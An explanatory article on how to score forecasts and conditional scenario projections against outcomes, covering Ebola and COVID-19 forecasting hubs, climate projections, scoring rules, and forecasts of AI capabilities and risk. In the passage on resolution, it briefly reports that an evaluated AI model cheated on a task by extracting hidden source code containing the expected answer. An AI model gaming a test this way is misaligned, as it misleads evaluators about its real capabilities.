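# Scoring AI risk forecasts and scenario projections against later outcomes

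## What separates a forecast from a scenario projection?

Legislators, companies and campaigners use predictions about what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do, and what harm they may cause, to argue for and against regulation. Some predictions name a date and a measurable outcome, and anyone can check them within months. Others are long narratives or probabilities of catastrophe, which people seldom revisit. Scoring a prediction means comparing it with the later outcome by a fixed rule. Epidemiologists have scored their own predictions on a large scale, and they distinguish forecasts from scenario projections, though the two can look identical in print.

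The same number can be read as a forecast or as a scenario projection. In May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus disease, a form of Ebola, and by 14 July laboratories had confirmed 2,073 cases. *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections* (Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 10,839 cases by 14 January 2027. That is the total if cases keep rising for 184 days at the average rate of the previous two weeks, 47.6 a day. A newspaper reader would probably miss this condition and expect nearly 11,000 cases by January. Two further scenarios, in which growth levels off along fitted curves, give lower totals, the lowest about 2,435.

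Suppose the January count turns out to be 5,000. Then 10,839 was badly wrong as a forecast but not as a scenario projection, because the daily rise it assumed did not continue. The projection could hardly have been wrong, since 184 more days at the July rate bring the total to 10,839 by arithmetic. The only uncertainty is whether that rate continues, and no probability is given for that. Most epidemic scenario projections can be wrong even when their assumptions come true, because they use a model to get from the assumption to the result, such as from the number of people vaccinated to the number of hospital admissions, and the model can be wrong.

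### The terms

A *forecast* is an unconditional statement of what will happen, ideally with probabilities. A *scenario projection* is a statement of what would happen if stated assumptions held, usually with no probability given for those assumptions. A *driver* is a factor that a scenario fixes by assumption, such as vaccine uptake or growth in computing power. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* (Runge, Shea and colleagues, 2024) points out that forecasters also make assumptions about behaviour and policy. Forecasters include their uncertainty about those assumptions in the forecast's probabilities, whereas scenario designers fix a few of the assumptions.

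Usage of these terms varies. Marc Baguelin, who has worked with the British government's pandemic modelling group, reserves "projection" for an extrapolation under unchanged conditions and "scenario" for one under changed conditions, according to the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness* by Nunes, Thommes and colleagues (2024). Both depend on a stated condition, so both are scenario projections as Runge and colleagues use the term.

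*Resolution* means deciding what the outcome was, using a rule fixed beforehand. The Congolese health authorities sometimes revised their cumulative totals as they cleaned the data, so a forecast for 14 January has to specify either the count published that day or a later, corrected one. AI measurements raise harder cases. In June 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. An evaluator can count such a run as a success or a failure, and that choice might determine whether a forecast of the model's score was right.

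*Prospective scoring* means scoring predictions recorded before anyone knew the outcome. Influenza modellers in the United States mostly lacked this in the early 2010s. At a workshop described by Nunes and colleagues, Rebecca Borchering of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said that most teams then published months or years after the season, each with its own targets and measures of success. The CDC began running a real-time forecasting challenge in the 2013–14 season. The change matters because a modeller who already has the season's whole curve can fit it closely without having predicted anything.

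*Pre-registration* means depositing a prediction, or the plan for judging it, in a dated public record before the outcome is known. This removes choices that an analyst could otherwise make afterwards. Mwenebitu and colleagues, for example, fitted their curves to 21 of the 53 situation reports they had, and they list as a limitation that no pre-specified rule selected those 21. Nothing suggests that the selection skewed the result, but readers can't rule it out.

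### Why forecasts stop at weeks

A small error in an epidemic's estimated growth rate can become a large error in a long-range forecast. If cases grow in proportion to their number, the count after *t* days is C₀e^(rt), where C₀ is today's count and r the daily growth rate. Overestimating r by 0.02 multiplies the prediction by e^(0.02t), making it about 15 per cent too high after one week and too high by a factor of 38 after 26 weeks. Growth in real epidemics slows long before then, and that slowing is also hard to predict. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty*, a preprint on American COVID-19 scenarios, lists three obstacles to forecasting beyond a few weeks: the complexity of disease systems, poor measurement of the epidemic's present state, and uncertainty about how human action will change transmission.

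Human action is the most awkward of these because people can respond to the forecast. The British modelling group declined to issue forecasts partly because members of the public or ministers who believe a forecast may act differently and so make it false. Its members also regarded behaviour, policy and the biology of the virus as outside their remit.

Scenario projections assume the drivers of an outcome instead of predicting them. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) explains that this lets modellers look further ahead, possibly at the expense of predicting what will happen. In the United States, one hub of modelling teams forecast COVID-19 one to four weeks ahead, while a sister hub projected scenarios over 12 to 52 weeks.

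Some modellers object to scenario projections. *Supporting COVID-19 policy-making with a predictive epidemiological multi-model warning system* describes a consortium that published only short-term forecasts. Its members held that nobody can meaningfully estimate the uncertainty of a scenario running over weeks or months, and that policy-makers struggle to tell a forecast from a scenario. The second objection has good support. Baguelin reported that the public and the media widely mistook his group's scenarios, which typically ran eight weeks ahead, for predictions. The first seems too strong, because a modeller can state a range for the outcome given the assumptions, and others can test that range in the weeks when the assumptions roughly hold.

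### What a scenario is for

Runge and colleagues treat a set of scenarios as an experiment in which each scenario acts as a treatment. They sort the factors that vary between scenarios into interventions, which some decision maker controls, and uncertainties, which nobody controls. A common design combines two factors at two levels each, giving four scenarios. They distinguish six purposes for a set of scenarios, and the choice of factors depends on the purpose.

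The simplest design is *decision making*, where modellers compare interventions, such as faster vaccination and stricter social distancing. A *value of information* design crosses an intervention with an uncertainty to learn whether the best choice depends on how that uncertainty resolves. In September 2021, for example, the American scenario hub crossed vaccination of children aged 5 to 11 with the arrival of a hypothetical new variant. Runge and colleagues consider this design the most important for decision makers because it can also show whether it is worth waiting for better data.

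Other designs vary uncertainties alone. In a *sensitivity analysis*, modellers look for the unknown that changes the result most. For *situational awareness*, they try to map the range of what is coming, so it matters that they bracket the driver, which means choosing a low and a high assumption so that its real value falls between them. Scenarios with vaccine coverage of 70 and 80 per cent, for example, bracket an actual coverage of 76 per cent. In *horizon scanning*, modellers deliberately explore plausible extremes, beyond what past data would suggest, so that officials can prepare for surprises or think of new measures.

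The remaining purpose, *forecasting*, joins the two kinds of statement. If a set of scenarios S₁, S₂, … covers the possibilities without overlap, and someone gives each a probability wᵢ, then the probability of an outcome Y is

P(Y) = Σ wᵢ · P(Y | Sᵢ).

If a new variant has a 0.2 chance of arriving, and hospitals would overflow with probability 0.6 if it arrives and 0.1 if it doesn't, the forecast probability of an overflow is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. Scenario authors usually leave out the probabilities of the scenarios themselves, here 0.2 and 0.8. Without them, even carefully modelled scenarios can't be combined into an overall probability of an overflow.

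### Useful without coming true

The American hub's first round, designed in December 2020, included a scenario with no vaccination. Nobody expected that future, because regulators had already authorised a vaccine and factories were producing it. Modellers needed the scenario to estimate how many deaths vaccination would prevent, by subtracting projected deaths with vaccination from projected deaths without it. Someone choosing between two policies needs to know the difference between their outcomes more than the outcome of either, and an error common to both scenarios partly cancels in the subtraction.

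The hub's value of information designs illustrate the same point. Six of its first 17 rounds used such a design, and in all six the preferred intervention stayed the same whichever assumption was used, so an official could choose without knowing which assumption would hold. Runge and colleagues also infer that the designers may have picked uncertainties that mattered little to the choice.

They conclude that a scenario is well designed if it answers its users' question, even if its assumptions "do not materialize". This is a reasonable standard for design, but meeting it doesn't show that the projection was accurate. If a model overstates how well a vaccine works, its estimate of the difference between scenarios with and without vaccination will also be wrong, and nobody can observe the unvaccinated country to check. Some drivers, such as the effect of distancing rules and how much a variant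 escapes immunity, aren't measured even in the world that does occur. Runge and colleagues suggest that designers who want a later evaluation choose drivers that can eventually be measured.

### Four kinds of claim about AI

Public arguments about AI mix forecasts and scenario projections, often in the same document. Their claims fall into four kinds, based on how one would check them.

A *dated benchmark forecast*, which names a test, a score and a date, is the kind of AI claim most like a four-week epidemic forecast. For example, SWE-bench tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. In August 2025, a commenter in tdo's forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read *AI 2027*, a dated narrative of AI development, as requiring a SWE-bench score of 85 per cent by the end of that month. Anyone can check such a claim on the day if the forecaster has specified the version of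 the test and the tools the model may use.

An *extrapolated trend* continues a measured curve. The curve that people cite most is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

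p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon. A horizon of two hours does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, or that it can do whatever a person does in that time. METR gives both warnings in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

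The 2025 paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 model at about 110 minutes and the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. At that rate, reaching a 16-hour horizon takes a little over three doublings, or about 22 months. With the four-month doubling time given in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it takes about a year. The forecast "16 hours within 22 months" is wrong if no model reaches that horizon in time, but if it begins with "if the trend continues", a miss doesn't refute it, because a miss would mean the trend had not continued.

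Each new model can be used to check a trend forecast, as long as the test tasks can still measure it reliably. METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in mid-2026. According to Newsroom America, the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. A forecast therefore has to name the set of tasks as well as the number of hours.

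People can also extrapolate trends to outcomes that have no measure yet. Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if AI's present acceleration of AI research compounds. She started from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers could check her claim in November 2027, but only if someone first settles what would count as superintelligence and how outsiders could tell whether the acceleration had compounded.

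A *narrative scenario* such as *AI 2027* strings together many events, including choices by companies and governments. Readers can check its dated parts as the dates pass, but the whole is harder to judge. If each of ten steps has a 90 per cent chance given the steps before it, the chance that all ten occur is only 35 per cent. One missed step is therefore weak evidence about the general direction, and several correct ones do not establish the ending. People also disagree about which outcome to compare with the scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that time horizons come from benchmark tasks that a machine can grade, whereas work inside AI companies is messier, and he wants projections compared with that work.

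The last kind of claim is about the *probability of catastrophe*. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) judged in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress this fast would be likely to kill everyone, though he allowed that it might go well. RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. His claim is conditional, and it says "likely" instead of giving a number. Even "30 per cent by 2035" would be hard to score. If the catastrophe were human extinction, nobody would be left to score it. If 2035 passed without a catastrophe, that single result would fit a forecast of 1 per cent only somewhat better than one of 30 per cent. Evaluators can check the condition earlier by measuring each year whether AI research is speeding up.

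## How is a prediction scored, and what changes when it is conditional?

Evaluators use a scoring rule, which turns each prediction and its outcome into a number. They average these numbers over a long series of predictions to see whose probabilities were better, because a single outcome cannot show whether a probability of 30 per cent was right. Probabilities and ranges call for different rules, and no rule fully solves the problems that conditional predictions raise.

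### Yes-or-no events

The usual rule for an event that either happens or doesn't is the *Brier score*. If f is the stated probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the score is

(f − y)²,

and lower is better. Someone who gives an event a 70 per cent chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50 per cent to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens.

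The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. The proof takes one line. If the event's true probability is p, the expected score is

(p − f)² + p(1 − p),

as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when f equals p. A forecaster who believes in a 70 per cent chance therefore expects 0.21 from saying so and 0.30 from claiming certainty. If the rule were the plain distance between f and y, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 from honesty and 0.30 from claiming certainty, and would do better to exaggerate.

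Until its 2018–19 season, the CDC's influenza challenge used a score that gave forecasters credit for probability they had placed near the outcome as well as on it. This score was easier for practitioners to interpret, but it was improper, according to *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021).

The second term, p(1 − p), is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. It is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.01 for an event with a 1 per cent chance, so a perfect forecaster scores far better on rare events than on coin tosses. A low average Brier score may therefore just mean the questions were easy. Only forecasters who answered the same questions can be compared directly, and for rare harms even that comparison needs a very long series of forecasts.

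*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If 30 of 100 events occur, a forecaster who gave all 100 a probability of 30 per cent is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. A second forecaster gave 90 per cent to 20 of the events, of which 18 occurred, and 15 per cent to the other 80, of which 12 occurred. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores better, at 0.12, because the probabilities separate likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration alone doesn't show that a forecaster knows anything beyond the average rate.

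### Quantities and intervals

Most epidemic forecasts, and many AI forecasts, concern a quantity, such as a number of deaths or a time horizon in hours. Forecasters then usually give a central interval at a stated level. An 80 per cent interval leaves a 10 per cent chance below its lower end l and 10 per cent above its upper end u. For a level of 1 − α, the *interval score* is

IS = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l, or + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u,

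where y is now the observed quantity. An outcome inside the interval costs only the width, u − l. For an outcome outside it, the forecaster also pays a penalty proportional to the size of the miss. The penalty is steeper at higher levels, because someone who claims 95 per cent confidence should seldom miss. Each unit of miss costs 10 for an 80 per cent interval and 40 for a 95 per cent one.

Two forecasters might each give an 80 per cent interval for a time horizon, a bold one of 2 to 5 hours and a cautious one of 1 to 9 hours. Lower scores are better. If the outcome is 6 hours, the bold forecaster scores 13, which is 3 for the interval's width plus 10 × 1 for missing by an hour. The cautious forecaster scores 8 for width alone. If the outcome is 4 hours, both intervals contain it and the scores are 3 and 8. The bold forecaster scores better whenever the outcome is between 1.5 and 5.5 hours,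 so a narrow interval that slightly misses the outcome can beat a very wide one that contains it.

Forecasters often give several intervals and a median m. The *weighted interval score* (WIS) combines them:

WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) · ISₖ] / (K + ½),

where K is the number of intervals and ISₖ is the interval score at level 1 − αₖ. The weight αₖ/2 cancels the factor 2/αₖ in the penalty, so an hour's miss counts equally at every level. If both forecasters above had a median of 3 hours and gave no other interval, an outcome of 6 would give the bold one a WIS of (1.5 + 1.3)/1.5 = 1.87 and the cautious one (1.5 + 0.8)/1.5 = 1.53. An outcome of 4 would give them 0.53 and 0.87.

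The weighted interval score (WIS) is proper and is expressed in the units of the forecast. For a single-number forecast it equals the absolute error, so evaluators can compare a prediction of "3 hours" with a full distribution. The American COVID-19 forecasting hub asked each team for a median and 11 intervals at levels from 10 to 98 per cent.

*Coverage* is the share of outcomes that fall inside intervals of a stated level. It is the interval version of calibration and has the same weakness. A forecaster could reach 80 per cent coverage by giving an extremely wide interval on four questions out of five and an extremely narrow one on the fifth. Bracher and colleagues compared two models, KCDE and SARIMA, on one-week-ahead influenza forecasts for the 2016–17 season. KCDE's 80 per cent intervals covered all the outcomes and SARIMA's covered 88 per cent, so SARIMA's coverage was closer to the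 stated level. KCDE still had the better WIS, 0.25 percentage points against 0.35, because its intervals were about as narrow on average and its penalties for misses were smaller.

Forecasts can also have the right coverage at one level but be wrong elsewhere in the distribution. A finer check is to find the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. If the forecasts are calibrated, about a tenth of the outcomes fall in each tenth of the distribution. If the outcomes cluster at both ends, the forecasts were too narrow, and if they cluster in the middle, the forecasts were too wide.

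Proper rules can rank the same forecasts differently. The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, and higher is better. Bracher and colleagues consider two forecasts of a count, one centred on 60 and the other on 80 with a narrower spread, when the count turns out to be 190. The forecast centred on 60 has the better logarithmic score, −9.37 against −9.69, because its longer tail gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The forecast centred on 80 has the better WIS, 88.9 against 105.3, where lower is better. *Correction* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2022) gives these WIS figures in place of slightly wrong ones. If the count were of hospital beds, an official who prepared for the 95th percentile would have had 128 beds with the forecast centred on 80 and 118 with the other, both far too few, though 128 would have been more useful.

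The choice of score depends on how serious the consequences of a badly wrong forecast would be. The logarithmic score falls to minus infinity when a forecaster assigned zero probability to an event that then happened, while the worst possible Brier score is 1. Bracher and colleagues prefer the weighted interval score (WIS) for epidemics that are hard to predict, but accept that the logarithmic score may be more appropriate where a single misguided forecast would have very serious consequences.

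### Scores relative to a comparator

A WIS of 40 deaths may be excellent for California and terrible for Vermont, so evaluators usually divide a model's score by a comparator's. When many models have each skipped some weeks or places, they can compare the models in pairs. For a model i and its N rivals,

relative WIS(i) = [∏ⱼ WIS(i)/WIS(j)]^(1/N),

the geometric mean of its score ratios. A model with ratios of 0.5 and 0.8 against two rivals has a relative WIS of about 0.63. Each ratio uses only the predictions that both models made, so a team that forecast only the hardest weeks competes with the others on those weeks alone.

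Dividing a proper score by another model's average score makes it, strictly speaking, improper. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, note this but call the practice established and largely unproblematic. The choice of comparison model matters more. When a quantity is growing fast, a baseline that predicts no change is usually easy to beat, while one that continues the trend is much harder, though even this depends on the scale.

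### Raw units or doublings

Suppose two forecasters predict how far METR's time horizon will rise in a year. One expects it to double every 89 days and the other every 207 days, both within the range of published estimates. The first therefore predicts 4.10 doublings, or about a 17-fold increase, and the second predicts 1.76 doublings, or about a 3.4-fold increase. Suppose the horizon then rises eightfold, which is three doublings.

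| Forecast | Predicted growth | Error in raw multiples | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1× | 7.0 | 3.00 |
| Doubling every 207 days | 3.4× | 4.6 | 1.24 |
| Doubling every 89 days | 17× | 9.2 | 1.10 |

In raw units, the slower forecast is much closer, and the faster one does worse than a forecast of no progress. In doublings, the faster forecast is slightly closer, and both easily beat a forecast of no progress. The forecasts rank differently on the two scales for any outcome between about 7.6 and 10.3 times, so someone who chose the scale after seeing the result could declare either forecaster more accurate.

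Bosse and colleagues explain why this happens with epidemics. If a forecast starts from today's count and looks t days ahead, the error on a logarithmic scale is

|log ŷ − log y| = t · |r̂ − r|,

where ŷ is the predicted count, and r̂ and r are the predicted and actual average growth rates. Scoring logarithms thus amounts to scoring the growth rate. On the raw scale, equal mistakes about the growth rate get unequal penalties. If the true increase is eightfold, a forecast that is twice too high misses by 8 and one that is half the right size misses by only 4.

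They tested how a logarithmic scale changes the scores of COVID-19 case and death forecasts, using predictions made by seven models for 32 European locations between March 2021 and December 2022. On the raw scale, models scored worst when they missed a peak and kept predicting growth while cases were falling. The logarithmic scale penalized them more than the raw scale did for failing to foresee a rise from low numbers. Rankings based on average scores changed noticeably, but the hub's combined forecast ranked first on both scales.

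An evaluator has to take logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring them, because taking the logarithm of the finished score makes the score improper. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, a forecaster whose finished score was log-transformed did best by reporting a spread of 0.9 when the true spread was 1. Zeros have no logarithm, so evaluators usually add a small constant such as 1 to every value, but the constant changes how much weight small counts get and therefore changes the rankings.

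Bracher and colleagues defend the raw scale, arguing that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalized more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although both are off by a factor of two. This is persuasive when the quantity is itself the harm, such as the number of people harmed by AI systems, or the resource that officials must supply. For a claim about how fast AI capabilities are growing, doublings are the better unit because the forecasters disagree about the growth rate. Evaluators can also report scores on both scales, provided they announce this before the outcome is known.

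Errors grow the further ahead a forecast is made, especially for cumulative totals, so the longest-range forecasts can dominate an average over all time spans. Bracher and colleagues recommend also reporting a separate score for each time span.

### Wrong assumptions and wrong models

Evaluators can split a scenario projection's error between its assumption and its model. Let f(a) be the model's result under the assumed value a of a driver, and f(a*) its result under the value a* that actually occurred. Then

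y − f(a) = [y − f(a*)] + [f(a*) − f(a)].

The first bracket is the model's error and the second is the error due to the assumption.

In a hypothetical crude model, the time horizon grows in proportion to the computing power used for training. Its author assumes that computing power will rise eightfold, so he or she projects that the horizon will rise from 1 hour to 8. Computing power rises only fourfold, and the horizon reaches 6 hours. The projection is 2 hours too high, but given the actual computing power, the model would have produced 4 hours, which is 2 hours too low. If the horizon had reached 8 hours with the same fourfold rise, the projection would have matched the outcome even though the model would have produced only 4 hours, half the actual figure.

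Howerton and colleagues used this split to evaluate the American COVID-19 scenarios. They looked at the scenarios whose assumptions came closest to reality, because nobody had rerun the models with the real drivers to obtain f(a*). They suggest that rerunning the models afterwards might separate the errors better. Modellers would then need to keep a working copy of each model as it stood when they made the projection. A narrative about the future of AI often has no such model behind it, in which case nobody can calculate what its author would have projected under other assumptions.

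### Only one branch happens

Suppose an analyst says that an AI system has a 70 per cent chance of passing some threshold by a given date if computing power grows fast, and a 20 per cent chance if it grows slowly. Computing power grows slowly and no system passes. The analyst's Brier score is (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which is good, but it applies only to the 20 per cent forecast. The 70 per cent forecast, which may have been the one in the headlines, can't be scored because computing power didn't grow fast.

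Evaluators also cannot score an overall forecast unless the analyst states w, the probability of fast growth, because the chance of passing could be anything from 20 per cent (w = 0) to 70 per cent (w = 1). If a system did pass, the Brier score would be 0.64 with w = 0 and 0.09 with w = 1. An analyst who never stated w can suggest afterwards that fast growth was always likely, or that it never was. If the analyst records w in advance, evaluators can score the forecast of fast growth, the conditional forecast for the branch that occurred, and the overall forecast.

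Evaluators also need a rule for deciding which branch occurred. If "fast" means a fivefold annual increase and "slow" a twofold one, a threefold increase fits neither. They then have to pick the nearer branch or discard the prediction, unless the analyst set a cutoff between fast and slow in advance.

Conditional forecasts have the advantage that they can stay correct when people react to them. Boeken and colleagues describe a simplified epidemic in which officials impose distancing whenever the forecast chance of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. No unconditional forecast can be right in this example, because officials respond to a high forecast with distancing, which prevents the cases, and the virus spreads if the forecast is low. The conditional forecasts of many cases without distancing and few with it are correct whatever the officials do.

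But forecasters can manipulate their scores because nobody observes the outcome of the action not taken. In another of their examples, an official will choose whichever of two actions has the higher forecast chance of success. The true chances are 50 and 25 per cent. A forecaster who reports them honestly leads the official to choose the better action, and expects a Brier score of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 20 per cent for the better action and 25 per cent for the worse one leads the official to choose the worse. The 25 per cent forecast is correct, the expected score improves to about 0.19, and the false 20 per cent is never tested. The score improves because an outcome with a 25 per cent chance is easier to predict than one with a 50 per cent chance.

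Boeken and colleagues prove that when forecasts can influence which branch occurs, ordinary proper scoring rules do not in general guarantee honest conditional forecasts. One remedy is to divide each score by the probability that its branch would occur. This works only if every branch has some chance of being chosen and the evaluator knows or can estimate that chance, which is difficult for legislation because legislatures don't choose laws at random. Another remedy is to pay forecasters according to how well the decision turns out, which aligns their interests with the decision-maker's but gives a weaker test of their probabilities. The problem is smaller when the forecaster has no influence over which branch occurs, and larger when an AI company predicts what will happen with and without a law it opposes.

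### Correcting old climate projections

Climate scientists have tried to separate the two kinds of error in decades-old projections. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2001, with later observations. Each comparison runs from the projection's publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that was earlier.

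Temperature depends on *forcing*, the change in the planet's energy balance due to greenhouse gases, particles in the air and other factors, measured in watts per square metre. Future forcing depends largely on emissions, which climate modellers cannot predict from physics. For eight of the 17 projections, the assumed forcing differed significantly from later estimates of the real one. The evaluators therefore ran two tests. They compared the projected and observed temperature trends directly, and then they compared the warming per unit of forcing, using

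3.7 × ΔT/ΔF,

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing caused by humans, and 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. A projection passed if the 95 per cent interval for its difference from observations included zero.

On the direct comparison, 10 of the 17 projections passed. Four of the others overestimated warming and three underestimated it. After the correction for forcing, 14 passed, because five that had failed now passed and one that had passed now failed.

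J. M. Mitchell's 1970 projection was the one that dropped out. Several models of the 1970s left out the ocean's slow uptake of heat, so their atmosphere responded too strongly to forcing. They also left out every forcing agent except carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too low. The two errors roughly cancelled, and the projected temperatures were about right. On the direct comparison, Mitchell's projection scored 0.91, one of the best results, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. Corrected for forcing, it scored 0.41.

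The best-known case is James Hansen's 1988 projection, which featured in testimony to the US Congress. He and his colleagues gave three scenarios and described the middle one, B, as perhaps the most plausible. It overestimated later warming by about 54 per cent. Much of the excess came from the scenario's forcing, which rose 27 per cent faster than actual forcing, mainly because of methane and halocarbons. When judged on warming per unit of forcing, scenario B was consistent with observations, and its score rose from 0.48 to 0.79. Critics of the temperature forecast and defenders of the physics could both cite this evaluation.

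The rise from 10 to 14 is less impressive than it looks, because the average score was 0.69 on both tests. The corrected test may also be easier to pass, since uncertainty about the real forcing widens the margin of error. RealClimate (2019), a blog on climate science, cautioned that how to make the correction isn't obvious, because different kinds of forcing have different effects and the influence of airborne particles is poorly known. The correction also works poorly when the assumed forcing is very unlike the real forcing. Hansen's low scenario, C, held forcing roughly constant after 2000, and its score fell from 0.66 to 0.28 after the correction, although it came from the same model as B.

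Scoring a conditional prediction also requires deciding which steps count as assumptions and which belong to the model. McKitrick (2020), in a blog reply to the evaluation, describes the projected forcing as the output of a submodel that converts emissions into gas concentrations and then into forcing. Emissions depend on economics and policy, but the conversion is a matter of science. Correcting for forcing therefore excuses mistakes in the conversion as well as in the emissions. An AI forecaster who asked to be judged "given the computing power that companies actually used" might likewise escape blame for a poor model of how spending turns into computing power.

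In the climate evaluation, most of the models related warming to forcing about correctly, but several of the temperature forecasts that people drew from them were still wrong. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) notes that such checks have been possible only decades after publication, long after newer models had replaced the ones tested.

### Choosing the closest scenario afterwards

Publishing several scenarios makes it easy to be right about one of them. Suppose an author projects that some measure will grow by a factor of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Any result between 2 and 16 is then within about 41 per cent of one of the four. An author with no model could claim this success by spacing the numbers well.

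Comparing projected and observed temperatures directly can favor a scenario whose assumptions proved false. Among Hansen's three scenarios, C scored highest on this comparison, with 0.66 against 0.48 for B and 0.38 for A, but it assumed drastic cuts in emissions that didn't happen.

It is fairer to choose the scenario by its drivers, as Howerton and colleagues did, without looking at the outcome. An evaluator looks up the actual vaccine coverage and scores only the scenario that assumed the nearest figure. Even so, they warn that this can "tip the scales" against ordinary forecasts. The scenario is chosen using a driver that became known later, while a forecaster had to commit to one distribution before anyone knew it. The choice also still requires judgment, because a scenario with the right vaccine coverage may have the wrong variant, and the evaluator has to decide which matters more.

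Fixing a rule in advance for choosing which scenario to score removes the evaluator's discretion, but the choice still benefits from hindsight. Evaluators can account for this by giving a simple baseline the same information. For example, if the rule selects the AI scenario that assumed the right growth in computing power, they should compare it with a trend line that also uses the actual computing power. If the scenarios were published with probabilities, evaluators can instead score the probability-weighted combination as a forecast, without choosing a scenario.

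## How accurate were epidemic forecasts one to four weeks ahead?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American teams forecast deaths fairly well up to four weeks ahead. Their case forecasts were least reliable when cases were rising fast, which is when officials most needed them. Evaluators can score such short-term forecasts without choosing a scenario afterwards, and because outcomes arrive quickly, they can collect thousands of results within a year.

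### The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub

The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst opened the hub in April 2020. Universities, companies, government agencies and individuals uploaded forecasts to a public archive every week, all in the same format and with the same places, weeks and interval levels. The hub also announced that it would treat the counts compiled by Johns Hopkins University as the truth. Anyone could therefore score one team against another.

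The organisers added two models of their own, a baseline and an ensemble. The baseline uses last week's count as its median forecast for each of the coming weeks, and bases the width of its intervals on past week-to-week changes. The ensemble combines all the complete submissions. At first it averaged them, but from late July 2020 it took the median of the submitted values at each quantile level. If three teams put the 95th percentile for a state's deaths at 200, 220 and 900, the average is 440 and the median is 220, so one extreme forecast has little effect on the median. The CDC used the ensemble in its public communications.

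Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, describe two departures from this design. The hub asked for unconditional forecasts, but most models relied on assumptions, often unstated, about how policy and behaviour would develop. Teams also submitted or changed about 6 per cent of the files more than a day after the deadline. The evaluators scored these late versions, trusting the teams' declarations that they were correcting coding errors and had used no later data.

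### Deaths

Cramer and colleagues scored forecasts of weekly deaths over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. They included the 28 models (counting the baseline and the ensemble) that had made complete forecasts in at least 60 per cent of those weeks. They scaled relative WIS so that the baseline scored 1.

Eighteen of the 28 models did better than the baseline, which assumed that next week would look like last week. The ensemble came first with a score of 0.61, meaning 39 per cent less error than the baseline after adjusting for how hard each model's questions were. The two best individual models scored 0.63 and 0.64. The worst scored 3.17, more than three times the baseline's error.

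The ensemble's 95 per cent intervals contained the outcome 90 per cent of the time, and its 50 per cent intervals contained it 53 per cent of the time. Most other models were overconfident. Three of them had 95 per cent intervals that contained the outcome only about a third of the time.

The ensemble made the best forecast less often than any other model, but it ranked in the top half for more than three quarters of its forecasts and was the only model to beat the baseline in every location. A median is never extreme, so in most weeks some other model comes closer. That model changes each time, and an official choosing a model in advance can't tell which it will be.

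Forecasts became less accurate at longer horizons, with about 76 per cent more error at four weeks than at one. The baseline's error grew faster, from an average weighted interval score (WIS) of 35.8 at one week to 70.1 at four. Eleven models beat the baseline one week ahead, and 19 did so four weeks ahead. Last week's count is a good guide to next week's, so modellers had more room to improve on the baseline at four weeks.

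Few teams forecast further ahead. Two teams forecast deaths 20 weeks ahead for all 50 states, and their average error, measured by the weighted interval score (WIS), was 2.9 to 4 times as high at 20 weeks as at one week. Accuracy did not clearly differ between 8 and 20 weeks. Much of the extra error came from underprediction, because the models gave too little probability to a new rise in deaths.

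Colonna, Nane and colleagues (2022) reached a less favourable conclusion about the same archive in *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA*. They examined four-week death forecasts for 2021, using only the 1,572 combinations of state and week for which every selected model had a forecast. Most models did worse than the baseline, which had the third-best overall score for its probabilities among 22 individual models. Only six of the 22 passed a statistical test of calibration.

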